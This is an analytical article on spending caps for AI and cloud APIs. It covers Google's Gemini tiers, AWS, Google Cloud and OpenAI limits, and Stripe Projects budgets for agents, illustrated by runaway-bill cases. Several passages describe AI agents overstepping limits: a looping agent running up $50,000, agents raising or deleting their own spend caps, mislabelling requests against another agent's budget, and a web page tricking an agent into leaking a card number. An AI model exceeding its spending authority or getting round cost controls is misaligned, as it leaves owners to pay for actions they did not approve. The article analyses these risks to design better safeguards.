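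| Tier 2 | $100 | 3 days | $2,000 |
| Tier 3 | $1,000 | 30 days | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

Google usually moves customers to a higher tier within ten minutes after they meet the criteria. When an account reaches its cap, Google pauses the Gemini API for every project on that account until the first of the next month. Customers can ask for a higher cap, and they can set lower ones on individual projects. Google enforces those project caps about ten minutes late, and the customer pays for any overrun.

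The next table applies each cap to the February theft, assuming an even rate of spending, no earlier charges that month, the same ten-minute delay and no upgrade during the theft.

| Cap | When the thief reaches it | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | After 9 minutes | About $540 |
| $2,000 | After 70 minutes | About $2,290 |
| $20,000 | After 11 hours 40 minutes | About $20,290 |
| $100,000 | Never | $82,314 |

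The first two results are very good. But a firm that spends $180 a month has paid $1,000 after six months, which qualifies it for Tier 3. If the Mexican firm had been a customer for that long, today's caps would have saved it at most about three quarters of the bill, and possibly nothing.

Payments for any Google Cloud product count towards a tier, so a customer can qualify without having used Gemini. Someone who has paid $50 a month for Maps since 2024 has now spent more than $1,000. They could start using Gemini with a cap of $20,000 or more, although their Maps payments don't show how much they can afford to spend on AI.

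### The Davies bill

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, had a budget of A$10 on his Google Cloud account but woke up to a bill that reached A$25,672.86, or about US$18,400. The budget only triggered an alert, which he received the next morning. The attack that ran up the bill seems to have taken place in April. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes the incident based on his posts.

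Davies had taken more care than most people would, with separate keys for each project, separate billing accounts and two-factor authentication. Months before the attack, he had published an application from AI Studio, Google's website for building with Gemini, and left it online at a public address that he hadn't shared. The attacker found the address and sent it more than 60,000 requests. Google's software attached Davies's key to each request, so the attacker didn't need to steal it.

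His account was in Tier 2, with a $2,000 cap, when the attack began. During the attack it crossed the $1,000 payment threshold for Tier 3, and Google upgraded it without telling him, raising the cap to at least $20,000. The bill never reached that amount, so the new cap had no effect. If the cap had stayed at $2,000 and been enforced promptly, he would have avoided nearly 90% of the bill.

Google's published criteria make this possible on an ordinary account:

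1. An attacker, or an agent stuck in a loop, runs up charges.
2. Google charges the card on file, which it can do before the month ends.
3. The payment goes through and takes the customer's total past the threshold for the next tier.
4. Google raises the cap, usually within ten minutes.

Google's design is flawed because it treats spending as evidence that an account can be trusted. A successful payment shows that the card works, but the owner may not have wanted what Google charged for and, during an attack, may not even know about the charge.

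The payment thresholds make this worse because each is lower than the cap it lifts. A customer must have paid $100 to lift the $250 cap and $1,000 to lift the $2,000 cap. The two lower caps are therefore dependable only while an account is too young to move up, because after 30 days runaway spending can qualify it for the next tier before it reaches the current cap, provided Google collects the money quickly enough.

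Google had already charged A$10,000 to Davies's card when he saw the alert, and it charged another A$15,000 while he was talking to its support. It took him several days to reach a person. Google appears to have waived the bill, and his bank credited the payments that had gone through.

Refunds in these cases seem to depend partly on publicity. Google told Danan it had found no evidence of fraud and refused to refund him. After The Register published Johnson's article, Google reimbursed both customers named in it. Google also said it would keep raising limits automatically.

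### Prepayment as a tighter limit

For many new customers, a prepaid balance now limits spending before the tier cap does. Google introduced prepaid billing for new accounts in the United States, with other countries to follow, according to its *Prepay for the Gemini API to get more control over your spend*. New users now get it by default. They buy credit in advance, and all their keys stop working when the balance reaches zero.

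Google cut the minimum credit purchase from $10 to $5 in September, according to *Gemini Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation. A beginner with $5 of credit can lose about $5, far less than a $250 cap would allow. Google admits that it sometimes cuts off service late. It then shows a negative balance and deducts it from the customer's next purchase, if they make one.

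The protection largely disappears if the customer turns on auto-reload, which buys more credit whenever the balance runs low. Google recommends auto-reload to prevent interruptions, and its documentation gives the example of adding $100 whenever the balance falls below $30. Suppose a customer with a month-old account uses these settings, starting with $100 of credit, and their agent gets stuck in a loop that costs $20 an hour. The first reload comes after three and a half hours, and another follows every five hours. In less than two days the customer has paid a total of $1,000, which qualifies the account for the Tier 3 cap.

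Customers can set a monthly limit on automatic reloads, but it is optional. It would be safer for Google to ask for the limit whenever a customer turns on auto-reload. The customer is already on the right page and thinking about money, so answering would take only a few seconds.

Prepayment has also caused some trouble for existing customers. In a forum thread titled *Urgent Escalation*, a Google partner with about $25,000 in promotional credit reported losing access overnight. Support had said that accounts in Tiers 1 and 2 now had to prepay. According to Google's documentation, prepaid customers must buy some credit before they can use promotional credit.

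### Limits on the speed of spending

In June, according to Tech Dev Notes, Google added a section to its documentation about another limit, on how much an account can spend in any ten minutes. Google lists it as $10 in Tier 1 and $200 in Tiers 2 and 3. It applies only to some customers, depending on their billing history and standing.

At $10 every ten minutes, a thief would need more than four hours to spend $250. Tier 3's limit of $200 every ten minutes allows $1,200 an hour, or $57,600 over two days, which would have cut the February bill by only 30%. It would have helped Danan much more if his spending was as sudden as the charges on his card, since $200 is a small fraction of $10,138.

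The big advantage of this limit is that it does little harm when it stops a legitimate customer. The customer gets an error and can try again a few minutes later, when the earlier spending drops out of the ten-minute window, whereas hitting the monthly cap on the 17th may mean waiting two weeks. Google could therefore set this limit much closer to what each customer normally spends. For a firm that uses $180 a month, even $10 every ten minutes is generous.

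### Paying customers held at $250

Some customers disliked the caps from the start. Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps starting Apr 2026"*, asked on Google's developer forum why the company couldn't "just charge us and let us pay". Most later complaints there are about mistakes in how Google applied the caps. These complaints are self-reported, and people come to a support forum because something has gone wrong, so they don't show how common the mistakes are.

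Some customers couldn't get their spending caps raised. In *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), a user wrote in May that Google's billing page showed the account in Tier 2, with a $2,000 cap, but the API had refused all requests for more than eight days, after about $250 of spending. In *Gemini API 429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED*, another user manually paid $41.30 in April to trigger an upgrade. The billing page changed, but the old cap stayed in force. In *Gemini API Tier Upgrade Not Working*, a user who had spent nearly $2,000 without an upgrade called the result a "complete deadlock".

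Other accounts moved to a lower tier. *[Bug/Support] Tier 3-eligible billing account stuck on Tier 1* (2026) is the most detailed report. A customer who had paid Google €1,454.17 on 1 July and had no overdue balance found their account in Tier 1 on 17 July. The account had already spent €354.20 that month, more than the Tier 1 cap of about €219, so Google had paused all 39 of its projects at once.

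Google later restored the account. The customer then opened a second billing account and moved some test projects to it, so that another pause couldn't take everything down. In August, Google put the second account in Tier 3 and two days later dropped it to Tier 1. An automated email gave three possible reasons: a change in billing status, a failed payment, or Google's "automated fraud protection measures". The customer ruled out the first two and suspected that opening a second account had looked like fraud and triggered the second shutdown.

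Among the other users who joined the thread, one reported an 18-hour outage and another said a cancer research platform was down. A third wrote that Google had restored their account to Tier 3 and then downgraded it again almost immediately. Google's staff apologised and provided a form for reporting sudden downgrades. In a similar thread, *[Recurring Bug] Account Abruptly Downgraded from Tier 3 to Tier 1*, a staff member said the likely cause was an automated flag on the account.

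A fraud check that cuts a suspicious account's limit is reasonable, and someone in Davies's position would have welcomed one. But these customers say the check stopped all their projects with little or no warning. Google hasn't said how many of the accounts it downgraded were really compromised, so it is hard to know whether the check prevents enough fraud to justify the disruption.

A billing error can also trigger a cap, as the AWS pricing error of July 2026 would have. In August 2025, a pricing error led Google to charge developers for images they had never generated, and one reported more than $70,000 in charges. PPC Land (2026) argues that a cap of, say, $100 would have limited the damage. For a hobbyist, an outage caused by the cap is clearly better than such a bill, but it may not be for a company with customers of its own, particularly since Google promised to refund the charges.

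### Other limits that start switched on

Some other providers also limit customers by default, and mostly leave it to the customer to lift the limit. In July 2025, AWS introduced a free plan for new accounts, which includes credits and ends when they run out or after six months, unless the customer upgrades to a paid plan. Customers choose between the two plans when they sign up, which is close to the question that Last Week in AWS wanted AWS to ask. Customers who upgrade get ordinary billing with no cap.

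Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, sets a spending limit by default on subscriptions that include credit, such as its free trial. The limit equals the credit and customers can't change the amount, so anyone who needs to spend more has to remove the limit. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, sets a spend cap by default on its standard paid plan. The cap covers usage beyond the plan's allowance but not the cost of the database servers, so an agent that creates extra databases could still run up a bill.

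AWS also limits how many processors an account can run at once. New accounts start with a low quota for ordinary servers and often a quota of zero for the most powerful ones, which have graphics chips for AI. A limit like this would have suited the DN42 case. The five servers in that agent's plan have 240 processors in total, so if it launched them all, the operator's quota must already have been far above a new account's. AWS raises these quotas on request and also automatically as customers use more, which could repeat Google's mistake more slowly.

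Google has a second system of tiers for Vertex AI, based on a customer's total spending on eligible Vertex AI services over the previous 30 days. The tier determines how many tokens a minute the customer can count on and doesn't cap their spending. This system is better than the Gemini API's because payments for Maps don't count toward a customer's tier, and the tier drops if they stop using the service, but spending during an attack still counts toward it.

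### What should raise a limit

The simplest fix would be for Google to count only payments more than 30 days old when it raises a cap. Payments for an attacker's usage then couldn't raise the cap until the owner had had a month to notice and object. Davies's cap would have stayed at $2,000. Honest customers whose usage grows quickly would have to wait longer for a higher cap or ask for one.

This wouldn't have helped the Mexican firm if it had already made six months of real payments. For established customers, the cap could instead depend on their own spending, such as five times their highest monthly bill. The firm's cap would then have been about $900, which the thief would have reached in half an hour. Danan's past payments were all for Maps, so a cap based on Gemini spending would have kept him at the starting level. Setting the cap this way seems a much better use of payment history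 than a fixed jump to $20,000.

A cap based on past spending would cut off some customers just when demand for their product jumps. They need a quick way to raise it, and approval by Google's staff would be too slow, judging by how long Davies took to reach anybody. Google could instead message the account's owner when spending nears the cap and let them approve a higher one with a second factor, such as a code on their phone. Someone with only a stolen key couldn't approve the increase, and neither could an agent, unless the owner had given it access to the phone.

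The weakness of this approach is that an application that becomes popular at 3 a.m. would stop until somebody woke up. Owners who can't accept that could approve automatic increases in advance, up to a limit they set, much like the checkbox Willison proposed. Google's current system gives everyone automatic increases without asking, including people like Davies who thought they had a budget of A$10.

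Lowering a limit needs care too. When Google moved the July customer down to Tier 1, it counted the €354 they had already spent that month against the new €219 cap, so the service stopped immediately. If Google had counted only spending after the downgrade, the customer would have taken about ten days to reach the cap at their usual rate of about €21 a day. That is probably enough time to sort out a mistake. A thief spending at the February rate would have reached the cap in less than ten minutes.

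## Opt-in spending caps at AWS, Google Cloud and OpenAI

Google sets the amount of its Gemini tier caps and applies them to every account. OpenAI, AWS and Google Cloud offer opt-in caps that let customers choose the amount. OpenAI restored its caps in July 2026, AWS began releasing its own in September, and Google Cloud made its own generally available in November. The three providers' caps differ in how much they shut down and who pays when they take effect late.

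### AWS spend limits

AWS has so far released its spend limits to only some customers on paid plans. Each limit covers one project, and a customer can set limits on up to ten projects. When usage reaches the limit, AWS pauses the project and stops everything in it. If the customer then does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

The lowest limit AWS accepts is $20 or its conservative estimate of the customer's likely spending, whichever is greater. The estimate accounts for spending so far that month, the resources now running and the previous month's activity if that was high. AWS does this so that normal variation is unlikely to shut a project down. But a customer who has just had a $6,500 month, and probably wants a low limit more than ever, may be unable to set one of $100 for the next month.

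Customers can also turn on three early controls, which act when AWS predicts that the limit is some days away. Suppose a project has a $300 limit and has spent $50 by the tenth of the month, when a leak raises its costs to $15 a day. If AWS assumes that this rate will continue, the controls act as follows.

| Time before the limit | Spent so far | What AWS does |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 days | $195 | Blocks new resources |
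| About 5 days | $225 | Pauses idle servers, databases and model endpoints |
| About 4 days | $240 | Pauses the most expensive active resources |
| At the limit | $300 | Pauses the whole project |

This works well when unintended spending builds up slowly. The customer has a week to find the problem before the project shuts down, and AWS also sends notices at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit.

The early controls are much less useful against a one-day burst. The DN42 agent spent an average of $272 an hour, which would use up $300 in 66 minutes. At that rate, the first control could act a week early only if the limit were above about $45,700, the cost of seven days. With a $300 limit, the actions in all four rows of the table would probably trigger in the same cost-data update. AWS describes spend limits as a type of AWS Budgets, so billing lag could delay the pause itself by hours.

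The control on expensive resources can also do lasting damage. When reserved capacity for a Bedrock model is driving up a customer's costs, AWS deletes the reservation. If the customer has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own data), AWS deletes the fine-tuned model too, and the customer has to train it again. It seems odd for a cost control to delete something the customer may have paid a lot to make.

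The 90-day deletion is reasonable for customers who chose the limit and know about the deletion, but it would be a bad default. Customers who never open the settings page may not read emails from AWS either, so they could lose a project's data over a small overspend they never heard about.

### Google Cloud's spend caps

McMullin and Gupta (2026), in *Next-gen FinOps for the AI era*, announced Google Cloud's spending caps in April as a private preview. They wrote that many companies had already built their own cut-offs, some of which disconnected the payment method. A wider preview followed in July, and InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) reported the full release in November.

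The caps cover the Gemini API, the Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions. Google's April announcement also included Maps, but the current list doesn't. Ordinary rented servers are not on the list either, so these caps wouldn't stop an agent that launched too many of them.

Each cap applies to one service in one project, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. A customer who uses all four services in five projects therefore needs 20 caps. Customers can create them through an API, but they could easily cap Gemini and forget Cloud Run.

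Google enforces most caps using estimated costs, to reduce billing lag. The estimates use list prices and ignore discounts and credits, so a customer with a 20% discount and a $1,000 cap would be cut off after about $800 of real spending. That seems a fair tradeoff for a faster cap, since the customer can set a higher amount.

Google's cap is much less disruptive than the AWS pause. When spending passes the cap, Google blocks new requests but finishes those already in progress and bills for them. It doesn't delete anything, and storage and other fixed resources keep running and costing money.

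Google lifts the cap automatically on the first of the next month. An agent still retrying in a loop would then start spending again, with a full month's budget. At AWS, a paused project stays paused until the customer raises the limit.

Customers can also lift a Google cap by hand, but it then won't trigger again that month unless they raise the amount. If a customer reaches a $500 cap on the 4th and lifts it to finish an urgent job, the cap won't stop their agent if it gets stuck in a loop on the 10th. Most people who lift a cap probably mean to allow a bit more spending, so Google should ask them for a new amount when they lift it.

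### Who pays when a cap acts late

At Google, the customer pays for the overrun. Google Cloud recommends setting the cap slightly below the most the customer can afford.

AWS appears to absorb the overrun. It calls the spend limit "the most you'll pay" each month for a project, and its rules for reactivating a paused project mention usage "that was not charged". But AWS doesn't explicitly say that it never bills for the overrun. There may also be a drawback for customers who want to reactivate a project, because the new limit must be at least as high as the month's spending plus the uncharged usage.

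Suppose a project with a $100 limit uses $2,800 of services before AWS pauses it. A customer who leaves it paused apparently pays $100. To reopen it that month, they must raise the limit to at least $2,800, and AWS doesn't say whether it then charges the other $2,700. If it does, the customer must either pay the full $2,800 or leave the project paused, and AWS deletes a paused project's data after 90 days.

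The amounts can be large even when a cap acts quickly. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security business, reports a case in which an agent ran up about $50,000 in under an hour. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a financial services company had set the agent to sort out anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. With no attacker involved, the agent then tried repeatedly to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls and disrupting live transactions.

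The company is unnamed and the figures are round, so they are best taken as approximate. Spending $50,000 in under an hour works out to at least $833 a minute. The table shows how a $1,000 cap would have worked at exactly $833 a minute.

| Delay before the cap takes effect | Total bill | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $0 |
| 1 minute | $1,833 | $833 |
| 10 minutes | $9,333 | $8,333 |
| 1 hour | $50,000 | $49,000 |

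Google says project caps on the Gemini API take effect after a delay of about ten minutes. That delay hardly matters for an ordinary customer, but in this case it costs over $8,000. Google's advice to set the cap a little lower wouldn't help much. If a company could afford to lose only $5,000, no cap could guarantee that it stayed within that limit, because the delay alone costs more.

Only the provider can shorten the delay before a cap takes effect, which is a good reason for it to pay for at least most of the overrun. The main objection is that someone could set a $20 limit and deliberately use thousands of dollars of computing before it took effect. Low limits for new accounts would contain most of this abuse, and a provider could still charge for overruns where it found clear evidence of cheating.

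### OpenAI's withdrawn and restored limits

OpenAI introduced projects with a monthly spending cap in 2024. In *Managing your work in the API platform with Projects*, Willison quoted OpenAI's promise that requests over a project's limit "will be rejected". He was pleased that he could finally publish an odd demo without risking bankruptcy if it became popular.

OpenAI later turned the caps into alerts. The user who started the forum thread *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* noticed the change while looking at something else. In *Project limits not being respected*, a customer with dozens of projects set a $1 budget on a test project and found that the project could keep spending past that amount. The customer reported that OpenAI support confirmed the limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong. According to another thread, *Pricing page*, OpenAI's public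 pricing information also still stated that requests would stop at the budget.

It isn't clear when the caps stopped working. In *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, one user said the caps had been gone for about a year. Another, whose project had just reached $1,800 on a $1,000 cap, said their project caps had worked until five days earlier. OpenAI may have withdrawn the caps in stages, or from some accounts before others.

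OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its reasons for removing the caps. Users on its forum guessed at delayed usage data, operational complexity or a wish for more revenue. Delayed data is a plausible explanation but a weak reason to remove the caps altogether, because customers said the old caps usually stopped a project only slightly above its limit. OpenAI also kept enforcing its own monthly ceilings, as a user pointed out in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, so it could still cut customers off.

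Those ceilings were often too high to be useful. In *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, a customer reported that a former developer had misused one of the company's keys. The company normally spent about $200 a month, but OpenAI had set its limit at $200,000, and the company could not lower it. The customer noticed the misuse only because the account had bought credit twice in 24 hours instead of about once a month.

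Prepayment didn't always work as a cap either. In April 2026, a customer reported in *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026) that an automated agent had kept spending after the balance ran out because OpenAI's billing data lagged. This is one person's complaint, but it fits what is known about billing delays.

On 22 July, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced hard spend limits for whole organisations and individual projects. API requests return an error once spending reaches the limit. OpenAI's guide *Spend limits* warns that enforcement isn't instantaneous and that recorded spending can slightly exceed the limit. OpenAI doesn't say who pays for the excess, though presumably the customer does. It also gives no figure for the delay. A delay that is harmless for most customers could be expensive when spending runs at $833 a minute.

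OpenAI customers who want a spending cap have to turn on a switch labelled "Enforce a hard limit". If they enter a monthly limit and leave the switch off, OpenAI only monitors their spending. A customer could easily save a $50 limit and believe they had a cap. Anyone who enters a limit probably wants it enforced, so the switch should be on by default.

### Limits on a single run

A monthly cap has to leave room for a month of legitimate work. A company that normally spends $5,000 a month on agents needs a cap above that, and one bad run early in the month can use up all of it. A limit on each run can be much tighter, because a single task may normally cost only a few dollars.

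AWS limits individual runs in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. By default, it stops a run after 75 cycles of reasoning and action, or after an hour. Customers can also limit the number of tokens a run uses, but that limit has no default. The monthly caps at all three companies, by contrast, apply only to customers who opt in.

The accounting agent could make four calls a second, and each cost about $3.33. If it had made one paid call per cycle, the 75-cycle limit would have stopped it after about 18 seconds and $250. A time limit is a poor way to control spending at that speed. The agent spent the $50,000 in less than an hour, so the one-hour limit wouldn't have helped.

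A limit on each run doesn't restrict the number of runs. Many companies use software that automatically restarts failed jobs. If it restarted the accounting agent 200 times, the company would owe $50,000 even though each run stayed within its limit. The company therefore also needs a limit on total spending across runs.

AWS added something close to a spending cap in August 2026. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes limits on how many requests each user can make through its gateway, how many tokens a model can process for them and how long they can hold connections open. These limits apply across all the tools, models and agents behind the gateway. They limit usage instead of dollars, so customers have to work out what the allowed usage could cost.

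AWS's design guidance, *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, recommends budgets for each cycle, task and day. It also recommends checking these budgets before each call, outside the agent's control loop, so that the agent can't override the check. This is good advice, but a small customer would need time and skill to follow it.

A provider or intermediary can take on more of the work of limiting spending. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a gateway between applications and AI companies, added dollar limits to the gateway in June. The gateway calculates the cost of each request from the model's price and keeps a running total in real time. Customers can set limits by day, week or month. A company that usually spends $5,000 a month could set a daily limit of $500 and lose at most about a tenth of its usual monthly spending in one day.

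Some services can refuse an expensive job before it starts. AWS does this for quantum computing tasks, whose cost it can calculate in advance. If a student requests far too many repetitions of an experiment, AWS rejects the task and explains the cost. An agent's total cost is much harder to predict, but the provider could at least check the maximum cost of each call.

Being able to stop one run without stopping the rest also helps. In *Runaway Agent Issue*, a user reported ending a runaway AgentCore session by blocking Bedrock access for a role that other sessions shared. The block took 30 to 60 seconds to take effect and also broke those other sessions. At the accounting agent's rate of spending, the delay alone would have cost $417 to $833.

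### Who can lift a cap

A cap offers little protection if the agent can remove it. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, owners of an organisation or project can change its spending limits, while ordinary project members can use models but not change limits. The cap therefore still protects against an agent that has only a member's key. But people often give agents more access than necessary, as the DN42 operator did, and OpenAI's *Spend Limit* shows that anyone with an administrator's key can delete the organisation's limit with one API call.

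An agent might raise or remove a spending limit without any bad intent. If its requests start failing, it might look up the error code and find OpenAI's guide, which advises customers to raise or remove the limit if they want traffic to resume before the next month. An agent that is trying to finish its job, and has permission to change the limit, might well follow that advice.

AWS lets only project owners manage spend limits, and removing a limit takes effect immediately. Google requires a specific permission to configure or lift a cap, which makes it easier to prevent an agent from doing either. However, Google automatically lifts a cap that is in force if someone moves the project to another billing account, so an agent that can change a project's billing account may not need permission to lift the cap.

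Cloudflare lets customers set a separate budget for each agent, but the basic version relies on labels that an application attaches to its requests. An agent that writes its own labels could charge its calls to another agent's budget. A version that Cloudflare is testing with selected customers prevents this by verifying each agent's identity. Even then, an agent that also has a key for the AI company could bypass Cloudflare's gateway.

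Under the simplest rule, providers would refuse any change to a cap from a credential that can spend under it, and would require the same second-factor approval that would suit Google's tier caps. This would slightly inconvenience customers who manage everything with scripts.

### Making outages less damaging

Spending caps can take down a live service, which is the best argument for leaving them opt-in. OpenAI warns customers that a hard limit can interrupt production traffic. AWS designed its spend limits mainly for experiments and learning, and recommends them for live services only if a brief pause is acceptable.

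The harm an outage does depends largely on what the cap covers. Digital Matters' *AI API Spending Limits* (2026) advises people who run several websites to give each client or site its own project, with a hard cap and an alert at about half the cap. If one client's chatbot gets stuck in a loop, the other sites keep working. OpenAI lets an organisation create up to 2,000 projects by default, so this is practical even for quite large agencies.

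The same approach works for a company that uses an agent to develop its product. The agent gets its own project with a low cap, and the live product runs in another project with a high cap or none. This works less well if the live product is an agent, since a runaway loop may be in the same project as customers' requests.

A provider can also slow an agent down as it approaches its budget. AWS recommends this for high but normal usage, and a cut-off for runs that are clearly out of control. The accounting agent, which made about 250 calls a minute, shows why the cut-off is still necessary. Slowing it to 10 calls a minute would have given people much more time to respond, but the agent would still have spent $33 a minute, or $16,000 over an eight-hour night if nobody had been awake to stop it.

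Another option is to switch to a cheaper model. Cloudflare blocks further requests by default when spending reaches a limit, but customers can have it send them to a fallback model instead. This is clearly better than an outage for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but an agent that edits financial records could make expensive mistakes with a weaker model, so stopping it would be safer. A fallback also doesn't stop an agent that is stuck in a loop. At a tenth of the price, the accounting agent would still have spent $83 a minute.

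These measures make the outage objection much weaker for new projects than for established ones. A project usually has no users on its first day, so a hard cap can do little harm. The risk comes later, if the project becomes popular and its owner has forgotten about the cap. Legitimate growth is often gradual enough for advance warnings to work, and AWS already notifies customers when they are on track to reach their limit within ten days. A project that becomes popular overnight would still need a fallback model or a pre-approved higher cap.

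## Stripe Projects: a default budget for agents that buy services

Stripe Projects, a tool that agents can use to buy services from other companies, limits spending from the start, whereas AWS, Google Cloud and OpenAI leave customers to turn on their spending caps. Cloudflare (2026) announced on 30 April 2026 that an agent could use Stripe Projects to open a Cloudflare account, buy a domain and put an application online. By default, Stripe lets the agent spend at most $100 a month with any one provider, which is a sensible amount for a beginner's project. But an agent can spend $100 at each of several providers, and it may be able to raise the limit itself.

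The $100 figure comes from Cloudflare, which designed the system with Stripe. Stripe's current documentation uses $100 only as an example and doesn't state a default. *Stripe Projects*, a guide from Kernel, a company that rents web browsers to agents, says the default is "often" $50. Stripe may have changed the amount, or it may vary between customers, so customers should check their own limit before relying on it. Both figures are well below the $250 cap on a new Gemini account.

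### One purchase, step by step

A customer who has a Stripe account but has never used Cloudflare might ask an agent to build a website and put it on a new domain.

1. The customer signs in to Stripe, which confirms their identity to Cloudflare.
2. The agent searches Stripe's catalogue and chooses Cloudflare's domain registration.
3. Cloudflare finds no account under the customer's email address, so it creates one and sends back a credential for the agent. An existing Cloudflare customer would have to approve the agent's access first.
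4. The customer adds a card through Stripe, unless Stripe already has one. Stripe then gives Cloudflare a payment token, which lets Cloudflare charge the card without seeing its full number.
5. Cloudflare uses the token to request payment. Stripe checks the amount against the limit and approves or refuses the charge.

Stripe enforces the limit, so it works even if the provider has no spending cap of its own. Refusals are simple when the price is fixed. At the database company Prisma, if a plan costs more than the limit allows, the upgrade fails and the customer keeps their old plan (Lahtinen, 2026, *Your agent can now provision Prisma Postgres through Stripe*). Orb, which makes billing software, doesn't try another payment method after a refusal, because that would bypass the limit.

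The default budget will block some purchases that customers want. Prisma's most expensive listed plan costs $129 a month and Kernel's Start-Up plan costs $200, so both exceed the $100 limit. These refusals do little harm, because the customer finds out before depending on the plan. A refused renewal could do more harm. If $60 in usage charges came due alongside the $49 fee for a smaller Prisma plan, the total would exceed the limit and a payment would fail, perhaps for a database behind a live application.

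Stripe could count how often this happens. But neither Banna's *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls* nor Cloudflare's announcement gives figures for refused purchases, losses or customers who raised their limits, so it is hard to say how well the $100 default works in practice.

### Usage that the limit doesn't stop

The token limits how much a provider can collect, but many services charge only after the customer has used them. Stripe's *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide for companies that build this system into their own products, warns them not to assume that a service will shut down, or stay available, when a customer reaches the limit.

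An agent could therefore use $500 of a service before the provider asks for payment. A single request for $500 would fail, although the provider could have collected $100 by requesting smaller amounts along the way. Whether the customer owes the unpaid amount depends on the provider's terms.

Lahtinen writes that usage charges count towards the limit, so total spending "can't quietly climb past the number you set". That should be true of the money taken from the card, but the customer could still owe more than the limit unless the provider cuts off the service in time or writes off the excess.

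A provider that can't easily collect more than $100 has a good reason to cut off service promptly. This is an advantage over an ordinary card on file. Google had already charged A$10,000 to one when Davies saw his alert. But some providers' usage data may arrive too late for a prompt cutoff. Cloudflare processes each day's usage the next day, so its new default alert, set at $10 for pay-as-you-go accounts, arrives a day late. Cloudflare still suggests budget alerts to customers who raise Stripe's limit.

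### Why a token is safer than a card number

A card number works at most online shops, up to the card's credit limit, until somebody cancels the card. An agent that has the number could make a large purchase by mistake, or a malicious web page could trick the agent into giving the number away.

A payment token is much less useful to a thief than a card number. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, each token works for one seller, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date, and whoever issued it can revoke it at any time. The example in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* allows $10 and expires after 24 hours. If a card has a $5,000 credit limit, a thief with its number could spend $5,000 almost anywhere. A $100 token for Cloudflare would limit them to $100 at Cloudflare, and the customer could then cancel the token and keep using the card.

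The token doesn't protect the credentials the agent receives for each service. Stripe's tool saves these in plain text in a file on the customer's computer. Anyone who copied an API key from that file could use the service at the customer's expense, much as thieves used the three-person agency's Bedrock keys.

Stripe's limit also covers only charges that providers make through the token. Kernel says existing customers may keep their current billing when they connect their accounts, so that they don't pay twice. Stripe's limit presumably doesn't apply to charges billed that way, so an existing customer could easily think their agent's spending is capped at $100 when it isn't.

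### Who can raise the limit

One typed command raises the limit, and including the new amount in it skips the prompts. Stripe recommends this command on its help page to customers whose limit is blocking a purchase.

Agents use the same commands as people. Stripe's instructions for coding agents allow them to run any command that begins with "stripe", including the one that raises the limit. Stripe's documentation doesn't mention a separate approval by a person, so an agent with enough access could raise its own limit, as with OpenAI's caps.

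Some agent software may ask the user before buying. *Stripe Projects*, Teknium's set of instructions for the Hermes agent, tells the agent to show charges to the user before confirming them. That should help, but an agent can misread or ignore an instruction. Cloudflare says a person must accept its terms of service, yet Stripe's tool has an option that accepts providers' terms without prompting.

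Stripe has stricter rules for companies that build the system into their own products. A user must approve each increase in the limit, and coding agents must not contact Stripe's system directly. The company's server makes the request and records who approved it. Stripe should apply the same rule to its own tool.

Approval matters because the customer pays for the agent's mistakes. In its developer terms, Stripe (2026) makes customers responsible for everything their agents buy, including purchases caused by bugs or "hallucinations", unless a technical error by Stripe caused the purchase. The DN42 operator's argument for a refund would fail under these terms. If an agent raised its limit from $100 to $5,000 and spent the full amount, the customer would probably have to pay. Disputes about a service are between the customer and the provider, so a customer who connected eight providers might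 have to argue with eight companies.

### How a provider recognises an agent

Providers can set special limits for agents only if they can recognise them, and Stripe Projects gives them some clues. Requests for new accounts come through Stripe instead of the provider's sign-up page. Kernel issues separate credentials to accounts opened this way, so it can distinguish their use from a person's visits to its website. The payment token can identify the business that issued it and may include a score for how likely it is that a bot is using the token.

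These clues don't prove that the customer is an agent, since people can type the same commands. Banna reports that 70% of requests for API resources through Stripe's command-line tool come from agents, so the other 30% come from people and ordinary scripts. The bot score is also hard to use, because it comes with a recommendation to block or allow the payment, but sellers should expect legitimate agents to score high too.

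When an agent uses a person's ordinary login, the provider gets none of these clues and sees a familiar account with a valid password or key. The DN42 agent told the network's volunteers it was an AI, but AWS may have seen only the operator's key. Unusual speed might reveal an agent, but plenty of ordinary software is just as fast.

If providers limited only agents that identified themselves, customers would have a reason to share their own logins with agents. That would be more dangerous, because a person's login usually allows far more than an agent needs. It seems better to limit all new accounts and let customers create a separate credential with a lower limit for each agent.

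### Eight providers at $100 each

Stripe Projects connects to more than 60 providers, and the limit applies to each one separately. Stripe's Next.js SaaS Starter, a template for subscription software, lists eight providers. If each can charge $100, the total is:

8 × $100 = $800 a month

One application may not need all eight, since Netlify, Render and Vercel all offer hosting. But an agent that reaches its limit at Netlify could move to Render and then to Vercel, spending $300 on hosting without exceeding any provider's limit. Across 60 providers, the maximum would be $6,000 a month, almost as much as the DN42 bill.

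Customers can set what Stripe calls a global limit, but this also applies to each provider separately. The name is misleading, because most people would read the "global 50 USD per month spend cap" given as an example in Stripe's reference page, *projects billing*, as $50 in total. Lahtinen, writing for a company that sells through the system, describes the global limit as a single cap across everything in a project, which is wrong unless Stripe has changed the design since June.

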